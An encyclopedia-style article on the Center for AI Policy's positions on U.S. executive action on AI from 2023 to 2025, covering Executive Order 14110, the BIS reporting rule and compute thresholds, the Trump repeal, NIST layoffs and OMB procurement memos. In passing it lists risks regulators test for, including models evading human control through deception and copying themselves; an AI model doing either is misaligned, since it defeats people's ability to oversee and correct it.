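# Center for AI Policy positions on federal executive action on AI, 2023–2025

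## The Center for AI Policy and the tools of the executive branch

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a Washington advocacy group that lobbied from 2023 to 2025 for binding federal safety rules on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day). It mainly lobbied Congress, but Congress passed no such rules while CAIP existed, and much of the federal action on frontier AI in those years came from the president and the agencies that answer to the president. So CAIP also wrote to the agencies. Green-Lowe, its last executive director, counted 13 administrative filings by May 2025, compared with 406 meetings with congressional offices.

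### The group and its aims

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in June 2023. Its launch announcement lists Thomas Larsen as chief executive, Jason Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer. Green-Lowe, a former product-safety litigator, later took over as executive director and held the post until the group closed. CAIP's first funding came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. Its 501(c)(4) tax status let it campaign openly for particular bills and candidates, but donors could not deduct their gifts and many foundations could not give to it.

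In its first months, CAIP wanted a licensing system. Larsen (2023) described it in a letter of 18 October to the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the White House. A company would need a license from a new federal office before developing or deploying a new frontier model, and the office would grant one only if the planned safeguards matched the expected dangers. The office could also pause a project in a clear national security emergency. Larsen also asked for a registry of advanced AI chips and more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Larsen argued for mandatory rules because some companies would never adopt voluntary standards, and those that did had a financial motive to keep them weak.

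CAIP's request became somewhat milder over time. In its launch announcement, CAIP spoke of building a "stop button for AI" inside the government. By April 2025, its model bill relied mostly on private auditors, with a small federal office that could check their work and block a release. Green-Lowe explained that congressional staff responded to talk of a pause with "blank stares" but would listen to proposals for mandatory audits. CAIP still wanted the government to be able to stop AI development, but it did not ask the government to do so.

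Green-Lowe argued for concentrating on Congress because it can override very rich companies and seldom repeals its own laws. The argument bears on everything CAIP asked of presidents, since an executive order lasts only as long as a president wants it. Green-Lowe's example was the Biden order on AI, which President Trump had by then revoked.

CAIP ran out of money in the middle of 2025. It had reached its full staff of ten only in January, at a cost of about $1.6 million a year, and its income then fell by more than half. In May it had $150,000 left, a little over a month's spending. Kraus announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the last issue of CAIP's newsletter, that the group was closing "for the foreseeable future".

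It is less clear why the donors left. Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP's reputation among AI safety funders had quietly declined, and that none of the funders who refused offered a specific criticism. That September, a former employee gave a less flattering account in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* ("AIS" is AI safety), writing that CAIP had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that did not suit them, and that two founding members had left early amid disagreement over direction. The former employee also thought funders set the bar for advocacy too high, and credited the Survival and Flourishing Fund with backing CAIP more than once. Both accounts come from insiders, but the second is probably more reliable, because its writer initially blamed the funders and came to put more weight on CAIP's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funding world.

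### What a president can do without Congress

An executive order is a written directive from the president that binds the executive branch officials and agencies under the president's control. It can also reach private companies, but only through a power the president already holds. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* states that an order may have the force of law if the president issues it "pursuant to one of his granted powers". A president who wants to require something of AI companies therefore has to find an existing statute that allows it.

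A president can undo an executive order with a signature. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives the example of a rule requiring federal contractors to tell their workers they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed it, Bill Clinton revoked it within weeks of taking office in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. The National Constitution Center's *Defining the President’s Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* explains that Congress can also pass a law overriding an order that rests on power it delegated, or copy an order's text into a statute. Putting the text into a statute would prevent the next president from revoking the policy by executive order.

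A rule, or regulation, is slower to make and harder to remove. An agency with authority from a statute ordinarily publishes a draft, takes public comments, and then issues a final version that answers the significant ones. A final rule binds the companies it covers, usually with penalties. A new administration that wants to remove it generally has to go through notice and comment again and give reasons that will hold up in court, unless Congress overturns the rule first. A proposed rule, however, binds nobody, and a new administration can leave it unfinished, which matters for the reporting rule BIS proposed in 2024.

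The difference was already familiar from 2017, when the presidency changed parties. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump "Undo"?*, which summarizes research done for Congress on the Obama-to-Trump handover, notes that how easily a policy can be reversed depends on whether it was an order, an agency policy statement or a rule.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management, issues memos that tell agencies how they may use and buy technology. These memos don't bind companies directly, but they affect vendors through the terms of federal contracts. For example, if agencies may buy only tested AI, vendors must test their AI to sell it to them. A later OMB director can withdraw a memo and issue another without seeking public comment.

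The weakest instrument is the request for information, in which an agency asks the public for views before it decides on a policy. It binds neither the agency nor the respondents, and it leaves a successor nothing to undo. Its one attraction for a small group like CAIP was that anyone can reply.

### What the Biden order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies, on subjects from privacy to the labor market. Four parts of the order concern CAIP's requests.

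The first is company reporting. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showing an intent to develop one. The definition covers models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still counts if its maker has added safeguards meant to stop users from accessing these abilities.

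Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which let anyone who steals them run the model), and explain how they protected the training process and the weights from attackers. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

Companies also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and anything they had done in response. Until the government issued testing guidance, the reports had to include the results of any tests the company had run on four dangers: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

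The order required less than Biden said it did at the signing. Biden (2023), in *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, said companies would have to "prove" their most powerful systems safe before anyone could use them, and spoke of independent test results. The order contained no such approval step, and its reporting section did not require an outside tester. A company that reported alarming results would have met the reporting duty and could still have released the model. The order was far weaker than the licensing system in Larsen's letter, written twelve days earlier, and Biden partly conceded this in the same speech, saying "we still need Congress to act."

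The third part is testing standards. The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and to begin work on benchmarks for evaluating and auditing dangerous capabilities. The Energy Department was to build tools for checking whether a model could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats. A company had to report the tests it ran, but following NIST's guidelines was voluntary.

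The order required OMB to issue guidance within 150 days on agencies' own use of AI. Each agency would appoint a chief AI officer and follow minimum practices wherever its AI affected people's rights or safety. OMB was also to make recommendations on external testing and on independent checks of vendors' claims. These provisions did not cover independent regulators such as the Federal Communications Commission, which fall outside the order's definition of an agency.

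### The thresholds

Nobody can be sure what a model can do until it exists, so a definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply in advance. The order therefore added a measure that a company can calculate beforehand, the amount of computation used in training. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. These models are usually far smaller than chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed them.

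An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. The order counts both integer operations, which use only whole numbers, and floating-point operations, which use numbers stored as a fixed-length integer multiplied by a power of a fixed base (for example, 3.14 is 314 × 10^-2). Training mostly uses floating-point operations. Counting both types prevents developers from staying under the threshold just by training with whole-number arithmetic.

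By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or piece of a word:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the 10^26 threshold.

The threshold for clusters covered machines in a single data center, joined by links faster than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to train a model up to the general threshold, and about 17 minutes to reach the biological one. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, so reaching the general threshold would in practice take more like a month.

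### The Defense Production Act

Biden needed a statute to require any of this from private companies, and he chose the Defense Production Act of 1950. Congress passed it to mobilize industry during the Korean War. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the act began with seven sets of powers, including wage and price controls, and Congress let four of them expire in 1953.

GAO, the congressional audit office, describes the three titles of the Defense Production Act that remain in effect. Title I lets the government require companies to fill its orders first. Title III allows purchases and loans that expand production, and Title VII, among other things, lets agencies assess the country's industrial base. The AI order cites the Act as a whole, but a reporting requirement fits most naturally under Title VII because agencies need information from companies to assess an industry.

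Whether the Act covers AI safety is open to argument. Its declaration of policy refers to preparing for national defense and maintaining "the domestic industrial base", which are matters of supply. The order describes its reports in similar terms, as a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". A critic can fairly answer that the reports were prompted by worry about dangerous AI rather than scarce AI. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, noted that the order relied on a "Cold War–era law" for its testing and reporting requirements. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects more broadly that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention. That is a fair description of the Act's recent history, though Grabow mainly objects to subsidies,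 and a reporting requirement costs the government much less.

The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension to 30 September 2026. A reporting duty based on the Act needed the support of later Congresses as well as later presidents.

### Chronology, October 2023 to March 2025

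The dates of the Center for AI Policy's submissions come from its own list, except for the date of Larsen's letter, which comes from the letter itself and is earlier than the one listed.

- 18 October 2023: Larsen writes to the National AI Advisory Committee.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 20 February 2024: CAIP comments on revised export controls for AI chips.
- 29 March 2024: CAIP comments to the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency on models with openly published weights.
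- 1 May 2024: CAIP comments on proposed rules for cloud computing companies, which the Biden order had called for.
- September 2024: BIS proposes a rule to make the reporting duty permanent. On 16 September CAIP comments on NIST's draft guidelines against misuse of AI models.
- 8 October 2024: CAIP comments in support of the BIS rule.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes the Biden order.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Order 14179, which calls for an AI Action Plan.
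- February 2025: The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asks the public what the plan should contain.
- 11 March 2025: CAIP sends its answer.
- 18 March 2025: CAIP writes to OMB in favor of testing AI before agencies buy it.
- 19 March 2025: CAIP comments on the second draft of the misuse guidelines.

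## Support for the Biden order and its reporting rules

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP)'s list of policy posts contains no statement on the Biden order from October or November 2023. On 8 November, nine days after the signing, CAIP posted its *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023), which was Larsen's letter of 18 October with a new introduction. Neither mentions the order.

In *Reactions to the Executive Order*, Mowshowitz (2023) collected quick reactions from other people who worried about AI catastrophes and described the mood as "cautious optimism". CAIP had less reason to be pleased than most, because Larsen had asked for licensing and the order included none, as Axios noted in *What's in Biden's AI executive order* (2023).

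In March 2024, Green-Lowe used the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on the 2024 State of the Union* (2024) to address the White House directly, saying that AI safety "isn't just Congress's job" and asking for cybersecurity standards in federal grants, prosecution of AI companies that blatantly steal intellectual property, and protection of elections from deepfakes. None of these requests concerned the reporting duty, and only the first has much to do with frontier AI. CAIP's comments to agencies that year are a better guide to what it thought of the order.

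### Open models and cloud computing

The order told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended that the government get better at predicting when highly capable AI might arrive and prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The usual argument for restricting weights is that developers can't recall them once people have copied them, and users can train away the safeguards.

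The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, urged NTIA not to restrict open models. It pointed to past debates over encryption and argued that restrictions would slow innovation and reduce competition while doing little about the risk. NTIA took a position closer to this one, recommending that the government collect evidence on open models, compare it with set thresholds, and act only if the risks proved large enough. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had defended open models, welcomed the advice to preserve existing openness. CAIP got something like the monitoring it wanted, but not the limits on publication.

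CAIP's comment on cloud computing was more technical. It addressed rules that BIS proposed in January 2024 for American companies that rent out computing power. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) explained that these companies would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report transactions that could let a foreigner train a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. A provider could avoid the identity checks by adopting a program to deter abuse.

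The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024) objected that the Bureau of Industry and Security would mostly examine providers' written procedures and rarely check whether anyone followed them. CAIP wanted each provider to submit a small random sample of case studies every year, showing how it had treated actual customers. This would take little effort and address a real weakness, since a provider can write an excellent policy and ignore it. CAIP also asked for reports on foreign customers whose purchases could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It argued that the government could already require these reports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets presidents restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency.

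Critics doubted that the rule would work. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the Center for Data Innovation's parent organization, accepted the goal but called the proposed solutions ineffective. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks but wanted BIS to delay the AI monitoring until allies adopted similar rules. Without such rules, foreign customers who dislike American monitoring may be able to rent computers elsewhere, a problem that CAIP's case studies would not have solved.

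### How the reporting rule would have worked

BIS had already collected some information from AI developers through a mandatory survey. It sent the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful models. The rule BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September would have turned this single survey into a regular reporting requirement.

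BIS based its legal authority on a section of the Defense Production Act that lets the president demand information for studies of the defense industry. It argued that makers of weapons and security software would build advanced AI into their products, so the government needed to know who was developing it, how reliable it was, and how well companies protected it from attack. BIS also argued that adversaries might use the same models to develop weapons, which allowed it to ask for safety test results under a law about industrial supply.

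The duty would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organizations, and to anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centers could fall under it too. Such a person or organization had to notify BIS if it did either of two things, or planned to do so within six months:

- conduct a training run of more than 10^26 operations; or
- acquire or build a computing cluster with links faster than 300 gigabits a second and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second.

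The networking figure was three times the one in the Biden order. BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, and that the peak speed excludes gains from "sparsity", a shortcut that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero and can double its advertised speed. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models, which had a lower threshold.

To see what the training threshold means, suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Ten thousand chips together do 4 × 10^18, so the time they need is:

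10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 289 days

With 100,000 chips, the same run takes about 29 days. If each chip has a theoretical peak of 10^15 operations a second, the smaller cluster reaches a tenth of the cluster threshold and the larger one is exactly at it. One more chip would make the larger cluster reportable, even if its owner never trained a large model.

Notices were due by email on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. A company that decided in March to start a large training run in August would have to include the run in its April notice, which covered plans up to 15 October. It would then have 30 days to answer BIS's questions, 14 days to correct any answer BIS found incomplete, and 7 days to clarify an answer if BIS asked. Once the company had no more reportable activity, it would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

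The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to ask about the subjects covered by the Biden order, including training plans, protection of the weights and red-teaming results, but it could also ask about other things. The Defense Production Act would have kept the answers confidential unless the president decided that withholding them harmed national defense. The proposal gave BIS no power to approve or block a model.

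### CAIP's comment and the objections

The Center for AI Policy replied on 8 October with its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). It supported the quarterly schedule, accepted computing power as an "interim and evolving threshold", and agreed with BIS that the cost of compliance was small. It also suggested encrypted file sharing, a clearer description of what companies had to report, and a mention of critical infrastructure in the rule's background section.

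Businesses complained mainly about the reporting schedule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) saw no good reason for quarterly reports and wanted annual ones. CCIA, a technology trade group, used its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* to ask for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. It added that BIS itself would struggle to review so much material every quarter.

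Annual reports seem too infrequent for this industry, since a company with the 100,000 chips in the example could finish a dozen threshold-sized runs in a year. Even quarterly notices leave a gap. A company that decided on 20 April to start a 29-day run would finish it in May but not have to tell BIS until 15 July. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, offered a good solution, which was to keep the quarterly schedule but also have companies report unplanned large runs promptly, for example within a business week. IAPS, another AI policy group, also asked for reports outside the regular schedule. MIRI thought intervals longer than six months would be insufficient, so CCIA's twice-yearly option was barely acceptable to MIRI, which was far more worried about AI than CCIA was.

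The two trade groups also thought BIS had underestimated the work, though neither offered its own estimate. BIS expected reporting to take a total of 5,000 hours a year, spread over zero to 15 companies. The Chamber divided 5,000 by 15 and took the result, 333 hours, as the most BIS expected of any company. That is the average if all 15 report. If only five did, the same total would allow 1,000 hours each. Still, the Chamber had surveyed its members, and it argued that each report would need time from engineers, model testers, sales forecasters and lawyers.

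CAIP was almost certainly right that the cost of reporting was small compared with the cost of building large models and running computing clusters. At $300 an hour, 333 hours cost about $100,000. If the true burden were ten times higher, a company would pay $1 million a year, or 1% of the $100 million that Larsen's letter gave as the price of a large training run in 2023. The trade groups had a stronger argument about the demands on scarce experts' time, which money does not fully measure.

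The argument over the compute threshold is harder to settle. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation called computing power a poor measure of risk, because a harmless model might use more of it than a dangerous one. The Center wanted thresholds based on performance, and noted that the AI Safety Institute, another Commerce Department body, already judged models by their capabilities in its draft guidelines.

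MIRI agreed that compute was an imperfect measure. It estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, and its developer would no longer have to report it. MIRI also noted that further training and extra computation while a model is answering can make it more capable without adding much to the original training total. It still called compute the best measure available and asked BIS to keep updating the threshold.

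Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur whose reaction to the order Mowshowitz reprinted, had the opposite worry. He expected computing to become so cheap that small companies would cross a fixed threshold and face paperwork meant for large ones. His argument supports raising the threshold over time, while MIRI's supports lowering it. CAIP's phrase "interim and evolving" allows either change but doesn't specify which one BIS should make.

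On balance, CAIP was right to accept a compute threshold for this rule. BIS wanted notice before training began, when there is no performance to measure. After the model was tested, the rule would have required the company to report the results, so BIS would also have learned about performance. The Center for Data Innovation's criticism remains strong for models below the threshold, which could be dangerous without BIS ever learning of them.

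The Center for Data Innovation also worried about open-source projects, whose informal contributors may not know who "owns" or "possesses" the weights. This was a fair criticism of the wording but not yet a practical problem. BIS believed that all or nearly all models then in use fell below the threshold, and that the companies over either threshold were well-resourced technology firms.

CAIP and the trade groups agreed on other points. The encrypted platform CAIP proposed was a sensible alternative to email for information that thieves would want. CCIA also asked for something safer than email, and both trade groups wanted BIS to exempt the reports from public records requests. All three organizations wanted clearer instructions. The Chamber, for instance, could not tell whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported.

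CAIP's point about critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, may have had a legal purpose. BIS defended the rule mostly on the basis of military equipment. CAIP noted that both the order and the Defense Production Act mention critical infrastructure. Saying so in the rule would have made it easier to defend questions about dangers to civilians.

### CAIP's two reservations

CAIP urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly. Such a statute would have settled whether BIS could demand test results on bioweapons and self-copying software. It would also have given the reports a firmer legal basis than the rule had, since BIS listed the Biden order among the rule's legal authorities.

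CAIP was also concerned that reporting does not make companies behave safely. Companies have a financial incentive to release models quickly, and CAIP feared they would skimp on testing even if they had to report the results. It wanted Congress or regulators to change that incentive by requiring safety measures or clarifying when companies are liable for harm.

CAIP supported the reporting rule because it accepted that the government can't act on a danger it doesn't know about. It also warned that BIS would need enough staff and money to use the information. It suggested that BIS meet regularly with the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to learn which developments mattered to the military.

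The reports might also be unreliable, since the companies would write them. Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks, proposed a confidential channel for employees to tell the government what they knew. IAPS wanted a similar channel for employees and outsiders. To address this problem, CAIP later proposed outside audits.

### What became of the rule

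The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the Biden order a little over three months later. FR Tracker, a website that matches proposed federal rules with final ones, lists no final version of the BIS proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The quarterly reports never began, so nobody found out whether the Chamber was right about the burden or whether BIS would have done anything useful with the answers.

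The Defense Production Act power that BIS had relied on did not depend on the Biden order, so the new administration could have written its own reporting rule. In June 2026 it chose a voluntary arrangement instead. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), developers could give security agencies early access to their models, but the agencies could not block a release. By October, Conner (2026) described a framework much closer to the licensing that Larsen had wanted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, although the administration had not published the framework and it was unclear which models it covered.

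Advocates were still asking for mandatory disclosure that month. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). MIRI had suggested in 2024 that BIS ask companies for the same information.

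## What CAIP asked the Trump administration to keep

President Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day in office and left his officials to decide which of its projects should continue. Over the next two months, CAIP asked them to spare the AI experts at NIST and to keep testing AI models before the government bought them. CAIP got much of what it wanted on testing, though its requests were probably not the reason.

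### The repeal

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists 78 orders and memoranda that Trump canceled on 20 January 2025, and Biden's AI order is the 59th. In the introduction, Trump criticized diversity programs, border policy and climate rules but did not mention AI.

Three days later, Trump signed Order 14179, which told his advisers on science, national security, and AI and cryptocurrency to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order (Federal Register, 2025). They had to identify anything that might conflict with a new policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures, or propose doing so, where the law allowed. OMB had 60 days to revise its two memos on how agencies use and buy AI. The order also called for an AI Action Plan.

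The repeal immediately ended frontier developers' duty to share safety-test results with the government, as MacKenzie noted in *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*. The immediate loss was fairly small, because BIS had never finished its rule for regular reports. The leading companies had also promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to share safety information, though the government could not enforce that promise. In July 2024, TIME cited the promise as a reason to expect a repeal to have little immediate effect.

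Most of the finished work survived the repeal. The law firm Mintz (2025) called the repeal partly symbolic because agencies had already produced more than 60 studies and other documents. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the order's work was "completed, whether or not it's rescinded." Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next* explains that Trump also froze new regulations, which stopped the BIS reporting rule and the rule for cloud companies before they were finished.

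The AI Safety Institute (AISI) also survived the revocation of the Biden order, because the Commerce Department had set it up inside NIST under the department's existing powers. Many people thought the order had created AISI, because the government announced the institute one day later. The institute was popular with the industry too. Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir had joined a coalition of more than 45 organizations that wanted Congress to establish it in law. Congress had not done so, and the Commerce Secretary could still change or close AISI.

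Frazier (2025) observed in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* that Trump kept another Biden order, issued earlier that month, on data centers and their energy supply, perhaps because Trump wanted the industry to grow.

### The arguments for and against repeal

The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, so both sides had argued about it for months. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), a fact sheet on Order 14179, described the Biden order as "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". This was an exaggeration, since the order did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model.

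Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order would burden small businesses and could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. BIS expected the reporting duty to cover only well-resourced companies, so it would not have burdened small businesses. His complaint applies better to the order's many other instructions to agencies, some of which might have led to rules for smaller firms.

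Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, made a better argument in *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*. He thought Biden should have worked with Congress first, and that acting alone had "politicized this issue and derailed the bipartisan momentum" for a law. It is hard to know whether Congress would otherwise have passed one. More than 80 AI bills were before it in July 2024, and TIME wrote that none was likely to pass soon. But Thierer was right that Biden's approach was fragile, and some of the order's supporters drew a similar lesson. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order in the White House, told TIME that the dispute showed why Congress should legislate.

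Fields-Meyer also warned that repeal would remove protections against biased or unfair decisions by AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, said repeal would "feel like going back to ground zero". Her prediction was too gloomy, at least in the short run, because most of the finished work survived. TIME also reported a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach to AI over racing to be first. The poll is weak evidence of public opinion on the repeal, because people can want a careful approach without wanting this particular order.

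CAIP does not appear to have published a statement on the revocation itself. It had discussed Trump's promise to repeal the order in *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024), published on 7 November, two days after the election. CAIP accepted that the order could be improved but warned that a "careless or hasty repeal" could make safety testing less consistent and less rigorous. It was particularly worried that repeal might disrupt or end AISI's tests of models before release.

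CAIP also expected states and foreign governments to regulate more if Washington regulated less. Companies would then face different rules in different places, which CAIP said might leave them with more compliance work than before. This argument suited an administration that wanted to reduce burdens on business.

### CAIP's own action plan

CAIP published *CAIP Proposes 2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) the day after the revocation. This was two days before Trump ordered the administration's AI Action Plan, so it was not a comment on that plan, despite the similar title. CAIP addressed it mainly to Congress and did not mention the repeal. Its three themes came from *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), which CAIP had put to Congress the previous July.

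The first theme was whistleblower protection. CAIP noted that federal law protects people who report problems in meat safety, aviation and securities, but that no law does the same for AI employees. It wanted Congress to protect employees who reported that a company had broken the law, failed to keep a public safety commitment, or built a model that might cause critical harm. The last two categories matter most because a company could do either without breaking any law.

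On cybersecurity, CAIP wanted Congress to set up programs in which security researchers and AI companies would discuss good practice. It also asked one agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to "amend CIRCIA", the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, so that AI companies would have to report attacks. Only Congress can amend a law, but CISA was writing the rule to implement CIRCIA and could have tried to cover AI companies in it.

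The third theme was planning for failure. CAIP wanted the government to prepare for AI emergencies as it does for natural disasters. It also wanted to require companies training the most powerful models to write safety plans and share them with the government, ideally with outside bodies checking that the companies followed them.

### The NIST staff

In February 2025, news outlets reported that the government was about to dismiss roughly 500 probationary NIST employees. New federal employees are usually on probation for a year or two, during which the government can dismiss them more easily.

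On 19 February 2025, CAIP objected to the reported layoffs in *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute*, though it did not oppose dismissing probationary staff in general. Green-Lowe argued that the government had only recently begun serious work on AI safety, so most of the NIST experts who understood the worst dangers were on probation because they had just arrived from private companies. Dismissing them would, in Green-Lowe's view, save very little money, and the government would lose people who could tell when AI was likely to create nuclear or biological risks.

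This was a good argument because probation measures how long someone has held a job, and in a new field the newest employees may have the most useful knowledge. Green-Lowe went too far in calling AISI "the only office protecting us against catastrophe", since the Energy Department also had staff working on nuclear and biological threats from AI.

CAIP asked senior officials to make exceptions to the cuts. It appealed to Elon Musk, whose Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was leading them, by noting that he had just bid $97 billion for control of OpenAI while calling for it to become "safety-focused" again. It also asked Howard Lutnick, whom the Senate had confirmed as Commerce Secretary the day before, to explain publicly how he would protect the department's AI work.

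The figure of 500 described a reported plan, and CAIP added "if confirmed". It is unclear how many AI experts NIST lost, or whether anyone received an exception because of CAIP's appeal. AISI did not close, but in June 2026, when the administration wanted to test more models, Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) blamed DOGE for having "gutted" American security teams.

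### Testing before the government buys

The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Letter to OMB Supports AI Testing in Government Procurement* (2025) summarizes the letter CAIP sent to OMB on 17 March 2025, a week before OMB's deadline for revising its memos. CAIP wanted OMB to "maintain and improve" the requirements for testing models before purchase, and it named five risks to test for. It also wanted AISI to coordinate this testing across agencies.

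OMB published its new memos on 3 April, ten days late. The purchasing memo, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), covers some of CAIP's five risks much better than others.

| Risk | What CAIP wanted tested | Closest provision in M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | How often a model produces errors | Agencies must test offered systems where practicable, and contracts must let them keep checking performance |
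| Control | Whether a model follows human commands | OMB encourages agencies to make vendors correct unacceptable behavior |
| Model security | Whether a model withstands outside attacks | An agency official must authorize a system before it goes into use |
| Dangerous capabilities | Whether a model could take destructive action | None |
| Privacy | Whether a model protects classified data | Contracts must protect personal information and bar vendors from training commercial AI on non-public agency data without consent |

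An agency that runs its own evaluation of an AI system's performance must use data it has defined. OMB also recommends that the data resemble what the system will handle in use and that the vendor have no access to it, since a vendor that saw the test data could train its system on it. For example, a benefits agency could take a few hundred real inquiries, remove the personal details, and count how many a chatbot answered wrongly. If the agency lets the vendor run the tests, the vendor must report enough detail for someone else to verify or repeat them, where practicable. These rules apply to contracts whose bidding began on or after 30 September 2025.

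M-25-22 also has large gaps. It does not cover national security systems or the intelligence agencies, so it leaves out most systems that handle classified data, which was CAIP's main privacy concern. It exempts common commercial products with some AI built in, such as word processors.

The lack of any test for dangerous capabilities is the most important gap for frontier AI, but OMB had some excuse for it. An agency buying software to summarize documents wants to know whether the summaries are accurate. The risk that the same model could help someone build a weapon affects the whole country, whoever buys the software, and an ordinary purchasing office would not know how to test for it. The coordinating role CAIP suggested for AISI would have helped, because one expert office could have tested each model once and shared the results with every agency. Biden had already made AISI the main federal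 contact for AI companies in a national security memo, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk, but M-25-22 gives AISI no role.

The other new memo, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) told agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements but kept minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as people's rights, safety, or access to public services. Agencies must stop using any high-impact system whose risks they cannot adequately reduce.

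JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* lists testing before deployment, continued monitoring and human oversight among the safeguards. Agencies had a year to document that they complied. They could grant waivers but had to report them to OMB and disclose them publicly.

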